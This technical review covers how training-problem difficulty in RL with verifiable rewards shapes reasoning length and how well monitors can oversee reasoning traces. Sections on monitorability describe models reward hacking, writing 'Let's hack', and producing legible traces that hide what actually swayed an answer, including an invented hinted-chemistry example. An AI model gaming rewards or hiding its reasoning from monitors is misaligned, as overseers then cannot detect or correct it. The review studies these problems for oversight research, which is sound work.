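# How the Difficulty of Training Problems Shapes the Reasoning of RL-Trained Models and How Well It Can Be Overseen

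## Problem difficulty, reasoning traces and what an overseer needs from them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The problems range from easy for the model to nearly out of its reach, and developers usually choose the mix with training speed in mind.

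The proportions of easy and hard training problems may also matter for oversight. Suppose a developer trains two copies of one model with the same reward for the same number of steps, one on problems it already gets right at least half the time and the other on problems it mostly gets wrong. The developer could then check whether the copies reason differently, and whether someone reading a copy's trace can tell if it starts relying on a leaked answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports a small version of this experiment, in which the copy trained on hard problems wrote traces that revealed much less. Interpreting that result requires defining "hard" and what it means for a trace to reveal something.

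### How RLVR works

Each round of RLVR starts with a batch of problems. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at every problem. Each rollout contains a trace and a final answer. A program called the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. In *Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues, 2025), for example, the model makes 16 attempts per problem and puts each final answer in a box, and the verifier gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm, typically GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each attempt against the others on the same problem. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the better-scoring attempts more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable. The process then repeats with the next batch, and Xiong and colleagues do this 800 times in their main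 runs.

The verifier usually doesn't check the reasoning trace, so a sound derivation and an incoherent one earn the same reward if they end in the same boxed number. Xiong and colleagues add a small bonus, weighted at 0.1, for putting the reasoning in the designated place, but it depends only on the format.

### Difficulty is relative to the model

The standard measure of a problem's difficulty is the pass rate, the share of a model's rollouts on the problem that are correct. It estimates *p*, the probability that a new attempt by this model earns the reward. The difficulty mix of a training set is how its problems are distributed over the values of *p*. The same problems therefore form a different mix for a different model, and the mix shifts during training as the model improves. Bounhar and colleagues measured pass rates for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model with four billion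 parameters, and found many problems at 0 and at 1 and relatively few in between.

Human judgement is a poor substitute for this measurement. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of language models answered them, then compared this ranking with human-style measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of solution steps. The correlations were inconsistent and mostly weak. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on a set of grade-school word problems, but at −0.08 on a set of competition problems. *RIDE* (2025) similarly reports a rank correlation of about 0.34 between human difficulty ratings and models' error rates in mathematics. A curriculum that seems gentle to a teacher may therefore be difficult for the model.

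The pass rate also depends on how much the model may write. Developers cap the length of a rollout, and an attempt that hits the cap before reaching an answer scores 0. Bounhar and colleagues took 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 had never solved within 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and tried again with a cap of 42,000. Some became solvable, but it is a little unclear how many, because they call the fraction significant in the main text and "small yet non-trivial" in the appendix, with most problems still at low pass rates. At least some of the earlier failures were therefore due to the cap rather than to inability. *POPE* (2026), a method for training on hard problems, guards against this by allowing up to 32,000 tokens per attempt when estimating difficulty. The cap matters less for a model that writes little. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable,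 or Unmeasured?*, raised it from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens for a model with half a billion parameters, and the set of hard problems changed no more than it did when they simply repeated the measurement.

A wrong answer key can also cause a pass rate of zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a word problem about the total cost of two weeks of pills. The correct answer is $574, but the key lists 41, the cost for one day. A model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong every time, so the problem is counted as hard.

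### "Hard" means different things in different studies

Researchers use very different cut-offs for difficulty. The table shows four definitions and how each would classify a problem that a model solves 5 times in 16.

| Study | Hard | Easy | Solved 5 times in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 1 to 8 correct out of 16 | 8 to 16 correct out of 16 | Hard |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | 0 correct out of 8 | 8 correct out of 8 | Medium, most likely |
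| Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* | Under 10% correct | 10% or more correct | Easy |
| *POPE* | Almost never solved, even over many attempts | Everything else | Easy |

Apart from the problems solved exactly once in 16 tries, everything in Xiong and colleagues' hard set would count as easy under Chen and colleagues' definition. If hard problems damage a model in one experiment and have little effect in another, the reason may be that the two experiments used different problems. The models also differ, so even identical cut-offs wouldn't select the same problems. Results on "hard" training data can't be combined without checking how each study defined "hard".

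The labels are also noisy. If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 10%, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time (0.9^8), so a study with eight rollouts will often label the problem "never solved". Chakma and colleagues measured this noise on 1,023 competition problems, using a 10% threshold. They scored agreement between two labellings as the number of problems labelled hard in both, divided by the number labelled hard in either. Expected agreement was 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242. Of 218 problems that had earned no reward in at least one of five training runs, the model solved 116 at least once when given 128 fresh attempts at each.

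Most studies of difficulty use 8 or 16 attempts per problem, so their difficulty labels are imprecise for any single problem but more trustworthy for comparing large sets. This noise puts some problems in the wrong set, which would tend to shrink a real difference between models trained on easy problems and models trained on hard ones rather than create a false one.

### Why overseers read traces

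A model's reasoning trace often contains information that an overseer could not get from its actions and final outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect this. First, on tasks that need a long series of dependent steps, a standard Transformer has to use the trace as working memory, so some of its reasoning must appear there. Second, models tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't need to, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitors in 24 environments and found that, in almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions and outputs. According to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI already relies on monitors that read the trace to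 catch reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way the task's designers did not intend.

A clean trace is weaker evidence than an incriminating one, because a model that can do the bad reasoning in its internal activations can leave it out of the text. Korbak and colleagues warn against being reassured by a trace that looks harmless.

RLVR rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, and does not directly reward reasoning traces for being useful to an overseer. In one respect this helps the overseer, because a model that is not rewarded for a nice-looking trace has less reason to write a misleading one. But nothing in the reward keeps the trace complete or readable either. Its usefulness to an overseer is a by-product of training for correct answers, and may well depend on which problems the model trained on.

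### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

The faithfulness, legibility and monitorability of a reasoning trace are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how closely the trace reflects what produced the answer. Legibility is how easily a person or another model can follow the trace. Monitorability is how well a monitor reading the trace can detect some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model used a hint.

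An invented example shows how they come apart. A model gets a question about making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen: does the yield at equilibrium rise or fall as the temperature goes up? The correct answer is that it falls, and the model normally says so. This time the prompt also mentions that a professor thinks the yield rises. The model writes:

> Heat makes the molecules collide more often. More collisions mean more ammonia, so the yield rises.

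The trace is legible because anyone can follow it. It is almost certainly not faithful, since the professor's opinion changed the answer and the trace doesn't mention it. A monitor asked whether the hint swayed the model would probably answer no, so the trace is unmonitorable for that property. The same two sentences would be enough to monitor a different property, such as whether the model confuses the speed of a reaction with its yield.

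Legibility is a fairly weak requirement. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 to 4, and a confused or uninformative trace can still get full marks if a reader can follow the words. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. A trace in a language the user can't read may get full marks for coverage despite scoring badly on legibility.

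An overseer doesn't need a reasoning trace to be fully faithful. Guan and colleagues describe a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace isn't fully faithful because it omits a step of the computation, but a monitor that can do basic multiplication doesn't need that step. Faithfulness is also very hard to measure, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare the trace with it. Monitorability is easier to test, but a score always depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a better monitor gets more information from the same text.

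### Scoring a monitor with g-mean²

The usual monitorability score is g-mean². It multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a monitor has to spot answers that a hint influenced. Its true positive rate is the share of influenced answers that it flags, and its true negative rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. The score is the product of the two rates, and its name comes from the fact that this product is the square of their geometric mean. A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced answers and clears 70% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, one that flags nothing also scores 0, and one that flags answers by coin toss scores 0.25. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues prefer this score to F1, a more traditional accuracy score, because F1 doesn't count true negatives.

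In practice, nobody knows which individual answers the hint influenced, because a model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Xiong and colleagues, following earlier work at OpenAI, therefore estimate the hint's effect by running each problem with and without it. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 20% of attempts without the hint and 60% with it. The hint then accounts for 40 of those 60 points, or two thirds of the hinted answers, so the monitor needs to flag only two thirds of them to get a true positive rate of 1. If it flags half, its true positive rate is 0.5 divided by 0.67, or 0.75. The true negative rate is the geometric mean of the share of attempts the monitor clears when there was no hint and the share it clears when there was a hint but the model answered otherwise. The correction makes high scores easier to get, and in this example a monitor that flagged attempts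 by coin toss would score 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

The method is unreliable when the hint has little effect. Even if the hint has no real effect, roughly half the problems will show a positive one by chance, and the monitor will be penalized for failing to detect an influence that doesn't exist. Guan and colleagues traced an apparent drop in monitorability late in one of OpenAI's large training runs to this error. They fixed it by using some of the attempts to decide whether the hint worked and the rest to compute the score. Xiong and colleagues published before that fix and used four hinted attempts per problem, compared with OpenAI's 30, though they dropped test sets where the hint shifted answers by less than five percentage points overall. Differences of a few hundredths between their models could easily be noise.

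## How problem difficulty enters the training update

A model doesn't learn equally from all the training problems a developer chooses. Under GRPO, the number of correct rollouts on a problem determines how much that problem changes the model and whether the change comes mainly from a few successes or a few failures.

### The GRPO advantage

GRPO takes the group of N rollouts on a problem and converts each one's reward *r* into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages that rollout. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the formula:

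A = (r − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

When rewards are 1 or 0 and *k* of the N rollouts are correct, the mean is k/N and the standard deviation is √(k(N−k))/N. Substituting these gives:

- correct rollout: √((N−k)/k)
- wrong rollout: −√(k/(N−k))

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the same result in terms of the pass rate. For a group of eight, the values are:

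| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A single success on a problem the model nearly always fails therefore gets seven times the weight of any one failure, while on a problem it nearly always solves, the rare failure gets the large weight. Because the verifier doesn't check the reasoning, a lucky guess on a hard problem gets the same +2.65 as a correctly reasoned answer.

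GRPO also applies one advantage to every token in the rollout. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often that advantage is wrong for an individual step. They had another language model judge each step of a GRPO-trained model's solutions to 500 competition problems, without seeing the final answer. The judge rated 6.6% of the steps in correct solutions as wrong and 51.5% of the steps in incorrect solutions as right. GRPO would have reinforced those wrong steps and discouraged those right ones.

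A hard problem can change the model less than an evenly split one, even though its lone success gets a large advantage. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the +2.65 for one success in eight rollouts balances seven penalties of 0.38. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update from a group is the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by the contrast between its correct and wrong rollouts, meaning the difference between the weight changes that would make each kind more likely. (The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves out the limits that GRPO places on large changes.) The standard deviation is 0.33 with one success in eight and 0.5 with four, so for the same contrast, the hard problem moves the model about two thirds as far as the evenly split one. But the hard problem's one correct rollout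 carries half of the group's total weight, compared with an eighth for each rollout in the evenly split group, so the quality of that rollout matters a lot.

Strongly reinforcing correct answers doesn't always improve a model's performance on hard problems. Chen and colleagues trained with groups of eight rollouts and included exactly one correct rollout per update for every hard problem, replaying old successes where necessary. The model still didn't improve on many of the problems. Chakma and colleagues later found that, under ordinary GRPO, models do improve on problems like the ones that didn't improve, but at roughly a third of the rate for other hard problems.

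### Zero-variance groups

If the rollouts in a group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the rewards in such a zero-variance group, but it may still change a little because many set-ups add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on problems that the model could never solve, so only this penalty could change it.

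For a problem with pass rate *p*, the probability that a group is informative (contains both correct and wrong rollouts) is

1 − p^N − (1−p)^N

With eight rollouts per problem, the chance that a group is informative, meaning it contains both correct and wrong rollouts, is 99% for medium problems (pass rate 0.5) but only 34% for hard ones (0.05) or easy ones (0.95). A batch with 100 problems at each level would therefore yield about 34 hard, 99 medium and 34 easy informative groups. The model would learn from a mix of roughly 20% hard, 60% medium and 20% easy problems, even though the developer chose equal thirds. Hard groups also produce smaller updates, which lowers their share to about 17% by Bay and Yearick's formula, if the contrast between correct and wrong rollouts is the same at every difficulty.

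Real datasets lose a similar proportion. Bay and Yearick estimated this from the pass rates of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on 215,608 mathematics problems, each attempted 64 times. With groups of eight, 44% would have zero variance. The figure falls to 17% with groups of 64, and it can't fall much further because the model solved 11% of the problems every time or never.

Group size therefore also affects the effective difficulty mix, even when the problems are the same. At a pass rate of 0.05, the chance of an informative group rises from 34% with 8 rollouts to 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. The advantage of a lone success also rises, from 2.65 to 3.87 and then 7.94.

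Small groups also give a biased estimate of how rare a success is. At a pass rate of 0.05, the informative groups of eight are on average about 15% correct, because all-wrong groups are excluded. A success would get an advantage of 4.36 if the formula used the true pass rate, but it can get at most 2.65 in a group of eight. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this distortion in general and shows that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove it.

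### How the mix drifts during training

The effective mix drifts as pass rates rise. The table continues the example above, with invented pass rates for a later point in training.

| Problems, as labelled at the start | Starting pass rate | Share of informative groups | Later pass rate | Share of informative groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.05 | 20% | 0.20 | 48% |
| Medium | 0.50 | 60% | 0.80 | 48% |
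| Easy | 0.95 | 20% | 0.99 | 4% |

The problems that began as hard now supply nearly half of the informative groups, and the easy ones have almost vanished.

Measurements from real runs mostly fit this picture. In Yu and colleagues' GRPO run, which used groups of eight, the share of zero-variance groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. *TRiMS* (2026) reports all-wrong and all-correct groups separately. All-wrong groups made up more than half of the total early on and then declined, while all-correct groups persisted throughout. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large open training system, reports that the share of problems with every rollout correct kept rising.

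*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the same drift. It selected problems with current pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 throughout training. The model being trained kept getting about half of its attempts right, while successive batches became harder and harder for a frozen copy of the starting model. Models also sometimes start failing again on problems they had seemed to master. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026), three quarters of the informative groups at the end of training came from problems that had given zero-variance groups earlier, and formerly too-easy problems contributed on a similar scale to formerly too-hard ones.

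If researchers sort problems by difficulty once and then train for hundreds of rounds, the model trained on the hard problems may spend much of its time on problems that have become of medium difficulty for it.

### Dynamic sampling and the loss of easy problems

Zero-variance groups waste computation, and the usual remedy is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* introduced. The system generates rollouts for more problems than it needs, discards every zero-variance group and continues until the remaining groups fill the batch. Adding this step raised the score on a 2024 competition mathematics test from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the paper's techniques. However, it was added last, and the gain might have been different without the other techniques in place. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) dropped zero-variance groups without replacing them, which also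 raised the performance that training eventually reached.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports the one contrary result, that dynamic sampling with groups of eight held accuracy back after about step 75. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct responses to a problem and leave the inferior ones. That doesn't match the rule in *DAPO*, which keeps or discards whole groups, so either the explanation is wrong or the implementation differed from *DAPO*'s.

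*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for biasing training towards a narrow band of medium problems, a bias that plain GRPO shares because zero-variance groups contribute nothing whether or not they are removed. In the example with equal thirds, the informative groups split 20/60/20 under both methods, but dynamic sampling raises the informative share of the batch from about 56% to 100%. Giving hard problems a larger share requires sampling more of them or making more attempts at each, and *Reinforce-Ada* makes more attempts.

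Filtering out zero-variance groups also doesn't guarantee stable training on hard problems. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that, even with this filtering, training on a hard set could become unstable when rare correct rollouts appeared. Removing the KL penalty and the entropy term worked better.

Dynamic sampling takes a lot of compute, since a problem with a pass rate of 0.05 needs about three groups of eight attempts to produce one informative group. Many developers therefore remove problems that are unlikely to produce informative groups before training starts. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that rewards barely improved on an unfiltered mathematics dataset, but improved significantly once the developers kept only problems the model solved one to four times in eight attempts. *LongZero* (2026) keeps a question only if the model has answered it correctly at least once and incorrectly at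 least once, which left 13.1% of the questions for one model and 17.7% for another.

Other pipelines cut mainly at the easy end. *AgentOmnia* (2026) samples evenly from pass rates of 0 to 80%, and *P1-VL* (2026) first removes problems with pass rates above 70%, then lowers the limit in stages. The better argument for this asymmetry is that a hard problem will probably become more informative as the model improves, while an easy one will probably become less so, and the developer wants the model to gain new abilities. Avoiding zero-variance groups doesn't justify it, because a problem with a 95% pass rate is informative exactly as often as one with a 5% pass rate. Bounhar and colleagues warn that the model may learn to write at length because the remaining problems need longer solutions.

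Discarding easy problems also changes the kind of update the model gets. When a problem has a pass rate of 0.95, most informative groups contain seven successes and one failure, so the update mainly pushes the model away from an occasional mistake. Without these problems, a larger share of training reinforces rare successes.

### Removing the division by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO shouldn't divide by the standard deviation. When nearly all the rollouts on a problem get the same reward, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes the advantages larger. They call this a "question-level difficulty bias". Their variant, Dr. GRPO, uses only the reward minus the group mean as the advantage.

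With one success in eight, the mean is 0.125, so the success now gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The ratio within the group is still seven to one, but the comparison with other problems changes. Each success in an evenly split group now gets +0.5, so the rare success has 1.75 times the advantage of an ordinary one, down from 2.65 times. The hard problem's total update falls from about 66% to about 44% of the evenly split problem's.

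Medium problems produce the largest updates in GRPO with or without the division, although the term "difficulty bias" can suggest that GRPO favours hard ones. In the example with equal thirds, the hard problems supply about 17% of the total update with the division and 14% without it. The difference grows with group size. For the large mathematics dataset, Bay and Yearick calculate that if groups were very large, problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would supply 24.7% of the total with the division and 13.9% without it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the figures were 17.0% and 14.3%.

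This modest difference can add up. By the end of the simulation, the quarter of problems that started out hardest had an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But the simulation represented each problem by a single adjustable number, so learning one problem couldn't help or harm another. It also didn't model reasoning, so it couldn't show reasoning errors.

There is less evidence from language models. Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation and the division by rollout length at the same time, so their experiments can't isolate the effect of the first. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tested removing the division by the standard deviation separately, on a model with eight billion parameters. This raised the scores for expressing uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average,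 but the test didn't compare easy and hard training problems.

Dividing by the standard deviation also affects hard problems when the reward includes a small extra term, such as the format bonus of 0.1 that Xiong and colleagues use. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong and one also breaks the format. Seven rollouts then get a reward of 0.1 and one gets 0, so the group's variance is no longer zero. Because the standard deviation is small, dividing by it gives the badly formatted rollout an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer among eight. Without the division, its advantage would be −0.09. All-wrong groups are most common on hard problems, so training on these problems with the division may produce many large updates that teach the model only about formatting.

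## How training difficulty changes reasoning length

Training on hard problems often lengthens a model's responses, and training on easier ones often shortens them. Failed attempts are usually long to begin with. Fatemi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, averaged 14,269 tokens when it was wrong and 7,462 when it was right on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition. They argue that reinforcement learning adds to this because punishing failures makes a model write more, whether or not the extra text helps, and rewarding successes makes it write less. If they are right, a developer could shorten reasoning traces just by choosing easier problems.

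### The argument for PPO

The argument starts with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from any point in a response. Let V be its prediction just before the last token and *r* the reward that then arrives. The prediction error is R = r − V. PPO passes this error back through the response and shrinks it by a factor λ at each token, so a token *n* places before the end gets an advantage of about λⁿR. Over a long response these advantages add up to roughly R/(1−λ). The loss is minus their average over the response's T tokens, so for λ below 1:

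average loss ≈ −R / (T(1−λ))

Suppose λ = 0.95 and R = −0.5, which is the error for a wrong answer when the value network predicted 0. The loss is 0.5/(1,000 × 0.05) = 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, so the longer failure is penalized less. For a success with R = 1, the loss is −0.02 at 1,000 tokens and −0.002 at 10,000. Training minimizes the loss, so it favors the shorter success.

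The theorem also has an error term of up to ε/(1−λ), where ε is the largest change in the value network's prediction from one token to the next. This bound doesn't shrink as the response gets longer. In the 10,000-token example, a steady drift of 0.00005 per token in the right direction would cancel the main term.

### Does a lower loss push the model towards length?

A lower loss on long responses doesn't by itself push a model towards writing them. The optimizer can only make the tokens the model wrote more or less probable, so it can't lower the loss by swapping a short response for a long one. On a problem the model never solves, every response earns the same reward, −0.5, so an unbiased update would average out to zero.

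Dividing by T makes the update behave as if each failure earned a penalty proportional to 1/T, so moving probability from short failures to long ones counts as an improvement. The factor λ separately pushes toward longer responses by concentrating the penalty near the end, where the model decides to stop. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets only 0.6% of the full penalty, and most of the penalty falls on the last few dozen tokens.

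The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on how the developer implements PPO. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO's stated objective doesn't divide by response length, although all the popular open-source implementations they examined do.

The value network is a bigger problem for the argument. If it learns that a problem always ends in −0.5, then R = −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0, and the push disappears at every length. Fatemi and colleagues reply that a penalty for departing from its previous predictions always keeps the network's prediction somewhere between 0 and −0.5. But that penalty should only slow the learning, since the previous predictions also move closer to −0.5 at every step. The push towards longer responses should therefore be strongest early in training and fade on a small set of problems that the model sees repeatedly.

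### Experiments with PPO

Fatemi and colleagues first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it had never solved, even with extensive sampling. Responses grew longer as the loss fell, and they take this correlation as direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives length. But the loss would also fall if the value network were learning to predict failure. The growth in length is better evidence on its own, because the reward stayed at −0.5 even as responses got longer.

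They then trained on three sets of four AIME problems that the model sometimes solved, with mean pass rates of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.16. With both PPO and GRPO, responses got shorter on every set as accuracy rose. The middle set shares two problems with each of the others, so the three tests are not independent. All three mean pass rates fall within the range that Xiong and colleagues call hard. These experiments therefore compare problems the model never solves with hard problems it sometimes solves, rather than hard problems with easy ones.

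Some of this shortening is also automatic, because wrong answers tend to be longer and a more accurate model gives fewer of them. With the AIME averages above, raising accuracy from 25% to 75% would cut the mean length from about 12,600 tokens to 9,200, even if the average lengths of right and wrong answers didn't change.

The third experiment is more convincing. Fatemi and colleagues trained two reasoning models with PPO on just eight problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and then tested the models on other problems.

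| Test | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B length (tokens) | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |
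| Average | 57.0 → 58.4 | 6,848 → 3,119 | 71.6 → 72.1 | 5,249 → 3,149 |

Accuracy fell slightly on all three mathematics tests, so fewer failures can't explain these cuts in length. The small rise in average accuracy comes entirely from MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice science test. Fatemi and colleagues picked the checkpoints for short responses with reasonable accuracy, so the table shows a favourable point in each run.

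It is less clear that the easier problems caused the shortening, because the reward also directly penalized very long responses. A wrong boxed answer received −0.5 and a response with no boxed answer received −1, so a response that hit the 20,000-token limit before answering usually scored lower than a wrong one. A matching run on eight harder problems, with the same reward and limit, would have helped to separate the two possible causes.

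Song and Zheng (2025) come fairly close to a replication in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on a broad set of challenging problems, then on only MATH problems in a shorter second stage. Responses quickly became shorter in the second stage, but that stage also explicitly rewarded brevity whenever every attempt at a problem was correct, so we can't tell what changing the problems alone would have done.

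### Why GRPO gave the opposite result

When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four olympiad problems it could not solve, its responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every response in every group was wrong, so only the KL penalty could change the model. They suggest that responses got shorter because short responses incur a smaller penalty. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the KL penalty is zero when training starts and stays zero if the model doesn't change. Something else, perhaps numerical noise, must have changed the model first.

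Unsolvable problems therefore lengthened responses under PPO and shortened them under GRPO. In set-ups that drop the KL penalty, as Liu and colleagues do, an all-wrong group should have no effect on length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of these algorithms, describes a newer method, NGRPO, that adds an imaginary correct response to the group when computing advantages. This gives the real responses in an all-wrong group negative advantages, which could again push the model towards longer responses.

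### The dispute over dividing by length

GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, and researchers disagree about the effect. Suppose one of eight responses is correct, so each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. Dividing by length gives each token −0.00038 in a 1,000-token wrong response and −0.000038 in a 10,000-token one. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones. Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation.

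Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response has more tokens, so the per-token penalties add up to −0.38 whatever the length. This is correct, but the bias remains, because an unbiased update would give every token the full −0.38. Dividing by length therefore penalizes long failures too little.

The two groups still mostly agree on the direction of the effect. Fatemi and colleagues prove that, of two correct responses with the same advantage, the shorter one generally gets the larger update at its first token. This result relies on the same division. They also prove that a negative advantage lowers the probability of stopping where the response stopped. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the negative advantage also pushes down the probability of every earlier token, where the model chose to continue.

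The division affects hard and easy problems differently because they produce different mixes of successes and failures. With one success in eight, there are seven failures of different lengths, and the division penalizes the longest least. With seven successes in eight, it mainly increases the reinforcement of the shortest successes. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) also conclude that low accuracy leads to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones. They consider the effect minor in GRPO, where correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update, but larger in GSPO, a variant that applies its update limits to whole responses and in practice discards more of the wrong ones.

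The size of the effect also seems to depend on the model. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that GRPO's division left wrong responses much longer than correct ones in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no prior training in long reasoning. Training was stable on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They attribute the difference to how much a model's attempts at a single problem vary in length, since the division has a larger effect when lengths vary more. The standard deviation was 110% of the mean for the Qwen3 model and 45% for the DeepSeek model.

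Removing the division has a cost. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Dr. GRPO's updates are less biased but noisier.

Training settings unrelated to problem difficulty can also reverse a trend in response length. In preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues generated responses to 512 problems at a time and split them into several updates of 32 problems. Responses got shorter and test scores fell. When they used batches of 64 problems with a single update each, responses got steadily longer and scores did not fall. A change in length during one training run is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the training problems.

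### Easy problems under a token cap

Bounhar and colleagues tested keeping easy problems in the training set instead of discarding them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with GRPO in two stages. The first ran for 1,050 steps on a mix skewed towards moderately easy problems. This mix left out problems the model always solved but kept those it never solved. The second stage ran for 255 steps on about 14,500 harder problems, arranged from easier to harder. Both stages capped responses at 16,000 tokens, while the final tests allowed 42,000.

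| | Starting model | After the easy-skewed mix | After the harder curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, six tests (tokens) | 11,491 | 6,270 | 5,712 |
| Average accuracy, six tests | 61.7% | 63.9% | 68.6% |
| AIME 2025 length (tokens) | 21,090 | 10,604 | 9,368 |
| AIME 2025 accuracy | 73.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Omni-MATH-Hard length (tokens) | 29,642 | 12,380 | 11,612 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard accuracy | 4.6% | 35.8% | 47.4% |

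The final model used half as many tokens as the starting model and scored higher on average. But the gain came entirely from Omni-MATH-Hard, a set of olympiad problems, and average accuracy on the other five tests fell by about 0.4 points. The starting model's 4.6% on Omni-MATH-Hard is suspiciously low, since SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model that does worse on most of the other tests, got 35.3%. The starting model's responses averaged nearly 30,000 tokens, so many probably hit the length limit before they were finished.

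AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the three accuracies in the table correspond to 22, 18 and 21 correct answers. The drop after the first stage and the recovery after the second could both be largely noise.

Bounhar and colleagues attribute the shorter reasoning to the easy problems, which they call "length regularizers". They argue that these problems dominate training because most of the reward comes from short, solvable problems. But a problem that earns more reward doesn't necessarily contribute more to learning. A problem with a 95% pass rate is no more likely than one with a 5% pass rate to give an informative group, meaning one with both correct and incorrect answers.

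They also argue from information theory that each extra token can, on average, only reduce uncertainty about the final answer, so a model with no length penalty has an incentive to keep writing. But a model can become more certain of a wrong answer, and the verifier rewards only correct ones.

The token cap is at least as plausible a cause. An attempt that runs past the cap earns 0, so training reinforces only correct solutions that fit. This in effect penalizes length, and it affects hard problems most because their solutions are longest. More than 15% of responses hit the cap early in the first stage. The starting model scored about 33% on AIME 2025 with 16,000 tokens and 73.3% with 42,000, so learning to finish sooner could raise its score under a cap considerably.

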